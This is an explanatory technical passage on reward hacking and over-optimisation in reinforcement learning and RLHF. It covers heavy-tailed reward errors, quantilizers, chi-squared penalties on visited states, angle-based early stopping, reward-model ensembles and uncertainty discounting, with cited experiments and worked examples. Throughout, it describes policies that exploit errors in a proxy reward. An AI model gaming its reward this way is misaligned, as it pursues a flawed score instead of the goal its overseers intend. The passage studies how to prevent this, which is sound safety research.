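When the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can get the same gain in average score with less KL divergence from the base policy by favouring more extreme responses. Kwa and colleagues prove that with any such reward, some policies reach an average score as high as one likes at a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. Nearly all of such a policy's responses stay the same, so if the true value is not itself heavy-tailed, the average true value can end up no higher than under the base policy. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, a slightly misleading name because the optimisation is wasted but not necessarily disastrous.

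This trick stops working if the probability of an error falls exponentially with its size. When the chance of being overrated by more than t points is e⁻ᵗ, the same 10-point gain requires about 10 nats, however large the errors the policy exploits.

Kwa and colleagues also prove a reassuring result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of the true value. If the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises it without limit. The formula for the best policy explains why. When the score is true value plus error, exp(score/β) splits into one factor for each. The policy shifts towards larger errors, but it shifts towards better responses just as strongly as if there were no errors. (Strictly, the errors' tails must be thin enough for a best policy to exist at every β.)

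To find out which case applies in practice, the team scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each of two openly available reward models, which had about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They also used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The team then searched for token strings that the larger model would score very highly. The best one they found was so unlikely under the chat model that using it 1 per cent of the time would mean a divergence of 13.35 nats from that model, more than twice as much as picking the best of 1,000 responses. This would raise the average score by less than 0.03 points.

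This is decent evidence that those two models did not have the problem, but both are small and old by current standards. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues point out that a designer can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but the cap can introduce a new error. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for example, so a trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

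Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, which should not happen with light-tailed, independent errors. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true value, because the features a reward model overrates also make responses worse. In the example with three kinds of plan, no plan is overrated by more than 3 points, so the errors are not heavy-tailed, but they do depend on true value because the overrated plans are the harmful ones.

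### Capping how common anything can become

In the first row of the heavy-tail example, an event became 10,000 times as common at a cost of only 0.08 nats. If that event were a blackout, a small KL divergence would be little comfort. Marklund and colleagues cite Jessica Taylor's 2016 work on *quantilizers*, which rule out such increases. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's possible actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighted by how likely the base policy is to choose them. Whatever the proxy rewards,

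probability of any event ≤ base probability / q

Suppose the base policy does some serious harm with probability 0.0001. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1 per cent of the base policy's actions, as ranked by the proxy, does that harm with probability at most 0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.01. It reaches this bound if every harmful action ranks in the top 1 per cent. The bound holds even if the designer does not know what the harm is or why the proxy might favour it.

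In the example with three kinds of plan, sampling from the top 10 per cent gives a true value of 0.98, twice the best result with a KL penalty. The exploits' extra point does not make a quantilizer more likely to choose them, because it treats all plans in the top slice alike. With the top 0.1 per cent, however, it would choose only exploits and the true value would be −1, so q still has to suit the proxy.

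The same cap applies to benefits. If the base policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, sampling from the top 1 per cent solves it at most once in 10,000. The guarantee also assumes that the base policy is acceptably safe. It applies to each choice separately, so a 1 per cent risk per choice adds up over hundreds of choices.

Best-of-n sampling has nearly the same property. Choosing the best of 100 responses makes any kind of response at most 100 times as likely. The gold score can still fall under best-of-n sampling, so such a cap limits how much harm can grow but does not prevent over-optimisation.

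### Penalising unfamiliar situations

Laidlaw and colleagues keep a penalty but make two changes to what it measures. The first is to compare the states and actions that the two policies visit, not just the actions they choose in a given state. A car that steers slightly further left than usual at every moment takes almost the same actions as an ordinary driver, but it may end up in a ditch. A penalty on visited states would reflect that difference. The distinction matters less for a language model, because its state is just the text so far.

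Second, they replace KL divergence with *χ² divergence*. Both use the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio over the trained policy's outputs, while χ² divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. Raising an output's probability from one in a million to 1 per cent adds 0.08 to the KL divergence and about 100 to the χ² divergence.

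This choice makes it possible to guarantee an improvement. If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and both gains are in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

The square root is the most that errors in the proxy could have contributed to the proxy's gain. In the example, r is 0.95. At β = 0.5, the formula guarantees that the true value has risen by at least 0.27, and the actual rise is about 0.3. At β = 0.2, the formula no longer guarantees any gain, and the true value has fallen.

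Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on the traffic, pandemic and blood-glucose simulations, and on RLHF. They estimated the divergence by training a second network to distinguish the states visited by the two policies. In every environment, penalising divergence in visited states led to higher true reward than penalising divergence in actions. In some, it was difficult to find a weight for the action penalty that prevented reward hacking and still allowed a worthwhile improvement. The χ² version was also less sensitive to its weight than the KL version. But a designer who wants the guarantee has to know r, which means judging the true reward on a fair sample of the base policy's behaviour.

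### Stopping while every plausible objective still gains

Early stopping leaves the objective alone and ends training before the true reward falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a rule for when to do this from its geometric picture, in which the proxy and the true reward are directions in a space of policies. Suppose the designer does not know the true reward but is confident that its direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. Training should stop as soon as

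proxy gain per unit of distance moved < sin θ × the gain from moving straight in the proxy's direction

The proxy rises more slowly each time the policy reaches a limit and has to turn. If θ is 30 degrees, the rule allows training to continue until the proxy's rate of increase has halved, which happens when the policy is moving at 60 degrees to the proxy. The true reward could then be at 90 degrees to the movement, and might fall if the policy turned any further. If θ is 60 degrees, training has to stop when the rate falls below 87 per cent of the original.

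The researchers tested the rule on about 30,000 combinations of small simulated worlds and proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases without the rule, and never fell with it. However, stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type of world. Much of that loss occurred because about four cases in five had no decline to prevent, and the rule stops as soon as any reward within the angle might fall, even if most would still rise.

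The rule therefore works best where a decline would be much worse than a missed improvement. It also depends on θ, because if the true reward lies outside the assumed angle, the result can be as bad as with no rule. The paper suggests estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, but measuring how often a policy visits each state takes a lot of computation in a large environment.

Developers can stop training when an independent measure starts to fall. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, applying this rule to the stronger judge's scores would have ended training around step 240. This is much simpler than calculating angles, but it detects a decline only after it has begun, and only if that measure does not share the proxy's faults.

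### Distrusting doubtful scores

The methods so far treat a high score on a familiar output as trustworthy. Another approach is to estimate how reliable each score is. Coste and colleagues did this with their ensemble of five reward models. Besides the lowest of the five scores, they tried the average and

average − λ × variance

where λ is now the weight on disagreement. Take three responses, with λ = 0.5:

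| Response | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model badly overrates it | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | −6 |
| Decent | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All five overrate it | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The average ranks the first response above the decent one. The other two rules do not, but all three rank the last response highest. Coste's five models started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same labels, so they probably shared quite a few errors.

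With best-of-n sampling, subtracting the variance of the ensemble's scores from their average prevented the decline, as did taking the lowest score. Using the average alone still led to over-optimisation when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing quality, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large. The ensemble and the penalty seem to work well together because they address different errors. The ensemble lowers scores on which the models disagree, and the penalty discourages the policy from moving far enough to reach the errors they share.

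These experiments date from 2023 and used reward models of at most 1.3 billion parameters. Wolf and colleagues' later results with ensembles were mixed.

A more recent method also uses disagreement between people. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the estimated value of each action by a measure of doubt:

adjusted value = average estimate / (1 + λ × (a × disagreement between models + b × disagreement between annotators))

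The numbers a and b weight the two kinds of disagreement. The method assumes that the reward is most wrong where disagreement is greatest.

Singha tested an agent that discounts for disagreement, using grids with traps that give an attractive reward but harm the true objective. On the largest grid, this agent visited traps 93.6 per cent less often than a standard agent. On the smallest, an agent that measured two kinds of disagreement but did not discount for them still fell into the trap 13.5 times on average, compared with 16.2 for the standard agent. Discounting for only one kind, disagreement between models, reduced this to 4, and discounting for both reduced it to about zero.

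The test favoured the method because the three annotators were simulated and one was designed to rate the traps erratically, so the annotators were bound to disagree there. The discounted agent's true return was still negative, at −4.0 compared with −19.8, which is better evidence that it learned to avoid the trap than that it learned to do the task. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between the agent's observed and true returns, but the returns themselves differ by 13.1.

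The formula has another weakness when values are negative. An action worth −10 with a denominator of 5 gets an adjusted value of −2, which is higher than a value of −3 that is certain. An agent with only bad options would then prefer the uncertain ones. Subtracting a penalty, as Coste and colleagues do, avoids this.

### Changing the strength between rounds

If each round of revision improves the proxy, the designer should be able to optimise the next version harder. Suppose that, in the example with three kinds of plan, a second round of labelling lowers the exploits' score from 2 to 1.5. The best β then falls from 0.35 to about 0.22, and the true value at the best β rises from 0.49 to 0.76. Keeping β at 0.35 would now be too cautious, but using 0.22 in the first round would have produced a policy no better than the base policy.

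There is some evidence that a more accurate proxy can be optimised further before the true reward starts to fall. In the simulations in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the true reward peaked later when the proxy was closer to it, although the relationship was loose (a correlation of −0.34 between distance and the position of the peak). Gao's results for larger reward models and the formula for χ² divergence are consistent with this. When r rises from 0.8 to 0.99, a policy can move about 18 times as far in χ² divergence before the proxy's errors could account for the same share of its gain.

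*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* also describes a full procedure for revising the proxy along the way:

1. Optimise the current proxy until the stopping rule applies.
2. Ask for a better proxy and a smaller bound θ on its error.
3. If the rule now allows further movement, continue from the same policy. Otherwise, ask again.

If the error bounds in three successive rounds were 60, 30 and 10 degrees, training could continue until the proxy rose at 87, 50 and 17 per cent of its full rate, respectively. The paper proves that this procedure ends at the best policy for the true reward, assuming a source of new proxies whose errors shrink towards zero and whose error bounds are always correct. Human labellers provide neither, and the paper does not test the procedure with them.

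It is reasonable to infer that designers should relax the limits as their proxy improves, but none of these experiments compared changing limits with fixed ones over several rounds of human feedback. The main practical difficulty is knowing whether the proxy has improved. Higher accuracy on an old test set is weak evidence, as Raychev's judges showed, and designers have to measure r again whenever the base policy changes. If the labellers' standards have drifted, even a new measurement compares the proxy with a different objective.

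A better proxy also does not mean the designer can review the system less often, because the safe interval between reviews in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model shrinks as the system improves. A designer might reasonably weaken the KL penalty in a later round and still check the policy more often during training.
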